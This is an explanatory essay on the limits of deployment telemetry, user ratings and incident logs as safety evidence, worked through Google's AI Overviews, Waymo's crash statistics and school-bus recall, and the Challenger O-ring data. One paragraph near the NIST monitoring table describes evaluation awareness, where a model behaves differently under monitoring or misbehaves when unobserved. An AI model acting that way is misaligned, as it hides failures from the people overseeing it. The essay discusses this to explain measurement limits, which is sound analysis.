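# What deployment telemetry and user satisfaction can and cannot reveal about safety

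## Deployment data and the safety claims made from them

Deployment telemetry is data that a system records automatically while in real use, such as conversations, errors, session lengths and crashes. Companies that run AI systems collect a great deal of it, along with users' ratings and reports of harm. They use this data mainly to find faults and improve the product, but they also cite it publicly as evidence that a system is safe.

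Deployment data can reveal problems that testing before release misses. Developers test a system on inputs they thought of or sampled in advance, and no test set matches what millions of users will type. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all became safer partly by recording what went wrong in service. The difficulty lies in drawing conclusions about safety from such records.

### Four kinds of evidence

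Adoption metrics measure how many people or organisations use a system, how often and for how long. OpenAI's investment announcement *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and listed "stronger safety" among the things that improve as usage grows. In July 2026 the company reported more than a billion active users across its products and, according to CTV News, said that people use the technology more deeply as they gain confidence in it.

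In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares measured outcomes. It might show half its users shorter answers and check which half comes back more often the next day. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but only for the outcomes the company chose to measure and the period the test covers.

User ratings are the feedback people give the company on the answers they got. The most common form is the thumbs rating, an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer or a conversation.

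Incident logs list events in which a system caused harm or nearly did. Companies keep their own, and others are public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes two public ones. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI-related news headlines from around the world.

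Apart from public incident databases, nearly all deployment data sits on the company's own servers, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel points out in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026) that no independent source can corroborate the published figures.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups ask questions about samples of about 250,000 conversations each with its model Claude. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes this as, to Anthropic's knowledge, the first time that outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. According to the article's *Appendix* (2026), researchers received summaries and tallies, never the conversations, and Anthropic's staff reviewed the summaries before handing them over. The samples excluded business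 accounts and customers who connect their own software to Claude. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes an Anthropic account of an earlier fault in which privacy controls also limited its own engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

### Four claims that often run together

In May 2024 Google had to explain some absurd answers from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. One had recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post, Google wrote that users were more satisfied with their search results, that it had tested the feature on a share of live search traffic before launch, and that it had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. A reader could easily take away a single impression,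 that the feature is safe. That impression bundles together four claims:

1. Users like the system.
2. Observed failures are rare.
3. Unobserved failures are rare too.
4. The system will stay safe when its use or its abilities change.

Satisfaction is evidence of little except that users like the system. A user who gets a fluent wrong answer and never checks it is still satisfied. For example, one AI overview said the Bob Marley museum opened in 1987, when it opened in 1986, and few people who ask that question would notice the error.

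The museum example comes from *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article that the Miami Herald republished. For that article, Oumi, an AI startup, ran 4,326 searches from a standard test of factual questions. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that the test contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Those objections are a fair reason to doubt the exact percentages, but they explain little of the gap between Oumi's 1 wrong answer in 11 and Google's 1 violation in 7 million. The rates differ because Oumi counted mistakes and Google counted harmful or obscene content, so a claim that observed failures are rare is meaningless without a definition of failure.

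Google said it monitors feedback and outside reports, but it did not estimate what share of violations it misses.

The claim about the future is the most vulnerable of the four. Almost no one had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" until screenshots of the answer went viral, and then many people did. Such a change in the situations a system encounters is called distribution shift, and it makes past rates a poor guide to future ones. Changes to the system can also make old figures outdated. Google's upgrade made the overviews more accurate in Oumi's test, but the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%.

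Selection bias and survivorship bias also affect the data before anyone draws a conclusion. Selection bias occurs when some kinds of cases are more likely than others to enter a data set, so that the data set misrepresents the whole. For example, people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are unlikely to be typical users. Survivorship bias is the error of judging from the cases that remain after the failures have dropped out. If people stop using a chatbot because it served them badly, next year's satisfaction survey reaches only those who stayed.

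### From failures to records

The number of incidents that a company should expect to find in its log depends on three quantities:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × detection probability

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, measured in units such as conversations, miles or patient-years. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Detection probability is the chance that someone or something notices and records a failure that has happened.

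Suppose that people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot, that 1 conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, and that the company detects 5% of failures. Then there are 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 failures and 100 × 0.05 = 5 records. The other 95 failures leave no trace in the log. Now suppose that the next period's log holds a single incident. Any of the four histories below the first row would lead one to expect that:

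| What happened | Conversations | Failure rate | Detection probability | Failures | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| The system became safer | 10 million | 1 in 500,000 | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| People used it less | 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Detection got worse | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Use doubled and detection got much worse | 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 1 |

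In the bottom row the number of failures has doubled while the log has shrunk by four fifths.

A company usually knows its exposure, so it can divide the number of failures it detects by that exposure. The result is the failure rate multiplied by the probability of detection. Separating the two requires evidence about detection, not more counting of the same kind. For example, the company could plant known failures and see how many its monitoring catches. Google's figure of 1 in 7 million combines the two in this way. It is the true rate if Google found every violation, but if Google found one in a hundred, the true rate was 1 in 70,000.

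The relation also gives only an average. If failures are independent of one another, a log expected to hold five incidents will hold two or fewer about one time in eight, even if nothing has changed. Confidence limits show how much uncertainty this leaves. An empty log is even harder to interpret. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots and other physical AI systems, lists four possible causes besides safety: limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance.

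Some failures are also easier to detect than others. Suppose 10 of the 100 failures are conspicuous, each with a 41% chance of being detected, and the other 90 are quiet, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of logged incidents is still five, but about four of them are conspicuous. Anyone who used that log to decide what to fix would therefore focus on the less common kind of failure.

Records can also be false. Companies often use a model or rule, called a grader, to label conversations automatically, for example as harmful or harmless. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 would add about 1,000 false records to the five true ones. Anthropic warned its outside researchers that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, so the totals will overstate how often things go wrong.

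Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate exposure, the number of bad responses and the failure rate for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that people in the United States had about 4 million conversations in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it in roughly 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. Bad responses rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the failure rate fell from about 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the paper's simulation gave this reading only a 59% probability.

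A search of the AI Incident Database found only two matching cases for 2024, both suicides. Two cases out of 2.4 million bad responses is a detection probability of less than one in a million. Part of the gap is expected, because newspapers report deaths and lawsuits but have no way of hearing about an unhelpful reply.

California offers a rare chance to check a news-based count of incidents against a better one. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The database count stayed flat over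 the years with mileage data. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline was too uncertain to rule out chance.

A company can miss a fault even with access to all its telemetry. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three separate changes. These affected quality, not safety, but they show how detection can fail. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. One bug, which made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning, had passed human and automated code review and several layers of automated tests. Specific reports from users led the engineers to the causes.

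### What practitioners monitor and what they miss

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed this field in a report of March 2026, numbered AI 800-4. For it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants from government, industry and universities. They sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own difficulties:

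| Category | What it asks | A difficulty that participants or papers named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check against come late, cost a lot or do not exist; gradual drift is hard to spot |
| Operational | Is the service steady? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and can people understand the system? | Developers underuse telemetry and know little about who the users are |
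| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system keep to laws and policies? | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system help people flourish? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

The table does not include adoption metrics. Rao and colleagues treated them as out of scope because the number of users measures how widely a technology has spread, not how the system behaves.

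Many of the complaints from the workshops concern detection. One participant said that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Others saw few incentives to report incidents, and one expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys or that only unhappy people would answer them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also found that organisations define "incident" differently. NIST collected views and did not measure anything, so its list cannot show which of these problems does the most harm.

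A model with evaluation awareness recognises when it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. If a model misbehaves mainly when it expects no one to notice, the failures that matter most are the least likely to be detected, and a long log with no recorded failures is weak evidence that they are absent.

Readers can ask four questions about a safety claim based on deployment data: what the company counted, how much use the count covered, how likely the company was to detect a failure, and what it compared the result with. For AI Overviews, the rates of policy violations and wrong answers differ by a factor of more than half a million. Google calculated rates per unique query, so a question that a thousand people asked presumably counted once, however many of them read the bad answer. If nobody can even roughly estimate the chance of detection, the failure rate remains unknown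 even when the count is low. Google judged the overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature that also uses AI to pick out information, but a comparison with a page of plain links or with asking a librarian might have come out differently.

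## Waymo's driverless miles: how much a crash record proves

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can answer those four questions better than almost anyone else who runs an AI system, so if any deployment data can establish safety, Waymo's should. The company knows how far its cars have driven without a driver. A federal order requires it to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. People also drive the same streets, so its crash rate can be compared with theirs.

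By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers, counting every crash regardless of fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
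| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave almost the same percentages three months earlier, at 220 million miles. The top row is based on very few events. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over that distance, and Waymo had three.

The averages also combine crash types with very different results. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear collisions were only 48% below it and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

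### Where the human benchmark comes from

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A Waymo collision usually involves only one Waymo, so counting vehicles makes the comparison fair. Nationally, it raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

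Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so Waymo also weights human drivers' crash rates towards the areas where its cars drive most. This raises the benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly downtown, because dense districts have more crashes.

The most debatable step is a correction for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human benchmark accordingly. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is clearly right, since Waymo has to report crashes that a private driver can leave unreported. But the estimate is national, and under-reporting may differ from city to city. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That number is the expected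 count of human injury crashes minus Waymo's own count. Without the correction it would be about 510, so "at least" is too strong.

The airbag row is better evidence. It shows an 82% reduction even though Waymo doesn't correct for under-reporting there, which if anything makes the reduction look smaller. It also avoids the objection that a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

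The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo could beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, which makes their crash rate hard to calculate. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving recent car models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. The comparison is still not adjusted for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Critics summarised by Quartz add that the cars keep to mapped urban roads and that too much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners.

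### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, did its own comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

The researchers spent most of their effort deciding which crashes to count. Until 2025, the federal order made companies report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. That left 736 crashes across several companies. Based on the damage and injuries, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. Sixty-four of the remaining crashes involved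 driverless Waymos.

Which crashes to count is a judgement call, but the result would hold even if the researchers misjudged many of them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly discarded more than two thirds of the Waymo crashes that belonged in the count.

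The overall 68% reduction did not hold in every city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. Both San Francisco results can be true, because IIHS also counted minor crashes, covered an earlier period and used a different benchmark.

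IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. Other companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't tell how often their cars crash.

### What a clean record rules out

In Atlanta, Waymo had driven more than 5.4 million miles by the end of March 2026 without a crash that caused a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance.

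Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result, known as the rule of three, means that after zero failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that limit is about 1 in 1,000, whether the trials are car journeys or a chatbot's answers.

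Crashes are counted per mile rather than per trial, so the usual model is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the average is *m* events, the chance of exactly *k* is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/*k*!, and the chance of none is e⁻ᵐ. At *m* = 3 the chance of none is about 5%, which is the rule of three again. The 95% upper limit rises from 3 expected crashes to about 4.7 if one occurred, 6.3 if two did and 7.8 if three did.

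For Atlanta, *m* is 1.2 and e⁻¹·² is 0.30, so a driver as dangerous as the local humans would have had a clean record about 30% of the time. Ruling out the human rate would require enough crash-free miles that three crashes would be expected at that rate, which is 5.4 million × 3/1.2, or 13.5 million miles.

The newer figures bring Atlanta to 8.6 million miles, still with no serious crash. The same calculation works for every city:

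| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance that a human-level driver would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32 | 2 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

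The expected numbers, the chances and the number of crashes in each city follow from Waymo's rates and mileage. On this measure Waymo's dashboard shows a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, though the evidence is overwhelming in Los Angeles and suggestive at best in Atlanta. When Waymo announced that it had "reached statistical significance in Atlanta", it was referring to airbag and injury crashes, and for those the claim holds. Human drivers would have had about 24 airbag crashes over those 8.6 million miles, and Waymo had two.

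The 95% confidence level means that a driver with a rate above the limit would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what was known beforehand. The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that failures are independent and that the record includes every failure.

### Deaths

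In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, their paper, started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that average. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

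Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires even more driving. The random scatter in a count of *k* deaths is about √*k*, so the 95% margin is 1.96/√*k* of the count, and getting it down to 20% takes 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release and that developers would need other methods too.

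Waymo now drives 4 million miles a week, a distance that would take Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet more than two months. Its total of 271.3 million miles is just under their 275 million. But their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo was hardly to blame, but the crash still counts in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes in which drivers were blameless.

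At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. A fleet no safer than average would have one death or none about 21% of the time, and two or fewer about 43% of the time. Waymo has therefore not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles and does not publish a separate figure for deaths.

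Waymo should fairly soon have driven enough miles to rule out a death rate as high as that of human drivers. That takes about 435 million miles with one death on the record, and about 578 million with two. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach the first total in spring 2027 and the second around the end of that year, if nobody else dies. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take decades.

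In the meantime, the evidence on Waymo's death rate is indirect. Waymo has had three serious crashes where human drivers would be expected to have had 58, so its death rate is unlikely to be higher than theirs unless its serious crashes are far deadlier. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation covers only the ways human drivers cause deaths, and software could cause them in other ways.

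### Predicting the next stretch

A limit on the past rate is one thing, but a regulator or a passenger wants to know about the future. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, gave a discouraging answer in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Take someone who starts with no view about the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After a failure-free distance *t*, the high rates have become less plausible, each in proportion to e^(−rate × *t*). Averaging over the rates that remain, the chance of another distance *s* without failure is

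*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half, so a failure-free period gives even odds of another one as long. To be 90% sure that the next million miles will be failure-free, one first needs nine million failure-free miles. Littlewood and Strigini had aircraft software in mind, for which the target was a billionth of a failure per hour, and testing to that standard would take longer than recorded history.

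For Atlanta, the formula gives a 50% chance that the next 8.6 million miles will also pass without a serious crash. Most people who have seen the table above would expect better odds. If the cars have the same serious-crash rate in Atlanta as Waymo's average across all five areas, the chance is 91%. Where someone's estimate falls between 50% and 91% depends on how much they trust evidence from elsewhere to apply to Atlanta.

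Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed later, is a way to use such outside evidence without pretending to know more than one does. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply that. The conservative method asks for a single statement, for example "I am 80% sure that the rate is below *a*". It then considers every set of beliefs consistent with that statement and reports the one least favourable to the system. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the rate is below some tolerable level *b*, higher than *a*, is at least

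θe^(−*an*) / (θe^(−*an*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*bn*))

where θ is the initial confidence, here 0.8. The formula puts all the optimistic belief at *a*, the worst value it allows, and all the rest just above *b*, where a clean record does least to discredit it.

Here *b* is the human rate in Atlanta and *a* is a tenth of it. An assessor might be 80% sure in advance that Waymo's rate would be at most a tenth of the human rate. After 8.6 million clean miles, that assessor can be at least 96% sure that Waymo's rate is below the human rate. An assessor who started at 50% can be at least 85% sure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) and compared it with Kalra and Paddock's approach.

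This answers Littlewood and Strigini's result, but somebody has to justify the initial 80% with evidence from design reviews, simulation or other cities, and the assessor cannot count the same miles both as support for that figure and as new evidence.

### New software and new cities

Waymo keeps replacing its software, so the 271 million miles were driven by many versions. All these calculations treat those versions as one system with one failure rate. Strictly, *n* should restart at zero with each release, because the earlier miles were driven by different software.

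Waymo pools crash data across software versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. It approves each new version through tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy, and uses the pooled record only as a later check on that process. It is reasonable to treat old miles as evidence of how well Waymo's engineers and tests screen software in general, but only as weak evidence about the newest version.

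The crash record of a single software release is weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Waymo widely deployed one release in mid-September 2025 and finished replacing it in mid-November. At about 2 million miles a week, it drove about 18 million miles. If it had been five times as likely as Waymo's other software to cause a serious crash, the expected number of serious crashes over that distance would have been one, with a 37% chance of none. Injury crashes are more common. About 12 would be expected in 18 million miles, so a doubling to 24 would probably stand out.

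It is also unclear whether Waymo's crash record applies to new places. One reason to think it does is that Waymo's injury rate is similar in all five areas, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. But in July 2026 the company was preparing to go driverless in Denver, where it snows, and was starting to test a new car model. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and is keeping them off freeways until it has a final fix. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed this problem.

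### The school buses

The autumn 2025 release had a fault. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but then sometimes drove on while the children were still getting on or off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a change in how the new software release predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, it could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car move. Miles driven on earlier versions could not have revealed the fault, because those versions didn't have it.

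Waymo and NHTSA learned of the problem in different ways. Waymo says its own monitoring detected a first case on September 22, 2025, and that its engineers identified the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. The public learned of it from a video, also shot on September 22, of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. News coverage of the video prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries. NHTSA inferred that there had probably been more incidents, because the cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

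FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to review its own video. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, but the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Software picks out possible violations, the camera company's staff screen them and the district's police confirm them. By November 20 the district had 19 cases, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, notes that five of the 19 came after the company wrote that updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to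 stop driving during the hours when children travel, and Waymo declined.

The crash statistics had shown none of this because none of it involved a crash. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not appear in Waymo's table or trigger a crash report. By contrast, when a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, a mandatory report prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

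Waiting for a crash would not have been a sensible way to find the fault either. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ended in a collision with a child, Austin would see one collision in about 13 years at 1.5 passes a week. Waymo stressed in its recall report that no collisions had occurred and that its sensors still worked while the cars drove past. The working sensors offer some reassurance, but the lack of collisions offers very little. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* puts the district's later count at 24 violations, and by the rule of three, 24 passes without a collision only rule out a collision risk above about one in eight.

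Waymo also said that its fix had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports that about 8,000 drivers illegally passed Austin's buses between mid-August and February 10, or about 320 a week. Waymo's 1.5 a week before the fix was about 1/200 of that number. That was better than average only if Waymos made up more than 1/200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and the camera counts do not include that share.

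Waymo filed the recall on December 10, after Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether it planned to. Its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, also records that five human drivers passed the same bus. Fixing the autumn fault could not have prevented the January pass, because the remote assistant made the mistake.

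In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That period includes roughly 20 school weeks, in which the old Austin rate would lead us to expect 30 violations. By the rule of three, none in 20 weeks puts the upper limit at about one every seven weeks. So the improvement in Austin is real if Waymo's cars still meet as many buses and the police still check the footage as they did. The same lack of citations would be almost no evidence of improvement in a district without cameras on its buses.

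## Past success and wide use as evidence: the space shuttle and a hospital sepsis alert

Few systems have a record as long as Waymo's. When the space shuttle Challenger lifted off on January 28, 1986, NASA had launched 24 shuttle flights without losing a shuttle. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped lift the shuttle. NASA's contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to hold in the hot gas. The forecast for launch morning was 31°F, 22 degrees colder than the seals had been on any earlier flight. The night before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. NASA asked them to reconsider, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

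### The flights missing from the plot

Heat had damaged the seals between booster segments on seven earlier flights. Those seven flights alone show no clear trend with temperature. The coldest launch, at 53°F, had three damaged seals, but the warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the five in between had one each.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, managers looked only at the flights with damage when they considered temperature that night. The pattern appears once the other flights are included:

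| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged seals |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones.

Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, reanalysed the record in 1989. Their introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, explains that people left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights held no information about the effect of temperature. An incident log can lead to the same mistake. Records of failed chatbot conversations cannot show whether long conversations are riskier unless we also know how many long conversations went well.

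The statisticians used logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × temperature

Here *p* is the probability of damage, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the flight data. They then estimated how often damage would lead to a complete failure of a joint. They put the probability of a catastrophic failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if the launch had waited until the temperature reached 60°F. The 13% is an extrapolation, since no shuttle had flown with seals colder than 53°F, but the lack of data at 31°F was also a reason to wait.

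Accounts differ on who was to blame for the incomplete comparison. The Commission referred to managers, while Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, later blamed Thiokol's engineers for not drawing the full plot. In the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, a 1996 lecture, one of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, and three co-authors reply that the engineers could not have drawn it because they had seal temperatures for only two flights. Nobody had routinely calculated those temperatures because nobody had thought they mattered. When Boisjoly asked for more data in September 1985, he got none. Boisjoly had his own reputation to defend, but if he was right, the selection of data began years before the teleconference, when people decided what to record.

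The engineers did have a bench test, in which Arnie Thompson of Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, as happens in a booster joint at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes, although a booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second. The evidence was mixed, because four motors test-fired on the ground at 47°F to 50°F had sealed properly. Still, the bench test gave the engineers a reason to fear the cold that no count of successful flights could have given them.

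### Twenty-four flights without a loss

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, compares estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on a single flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

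The flight record could not settle the disagreement. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. So the record favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by a factor of only 1.3. It was stronger evidence against very high risks, since a shuttle with a 1 in 5 chance of disaster per flight would have survived 24 flights only about once in 200 tries. But by the rule of three, the record was still consistent with a risk as high as about 1 in 8.

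Feynman therefore looked at similar rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each shuttle flew with two solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

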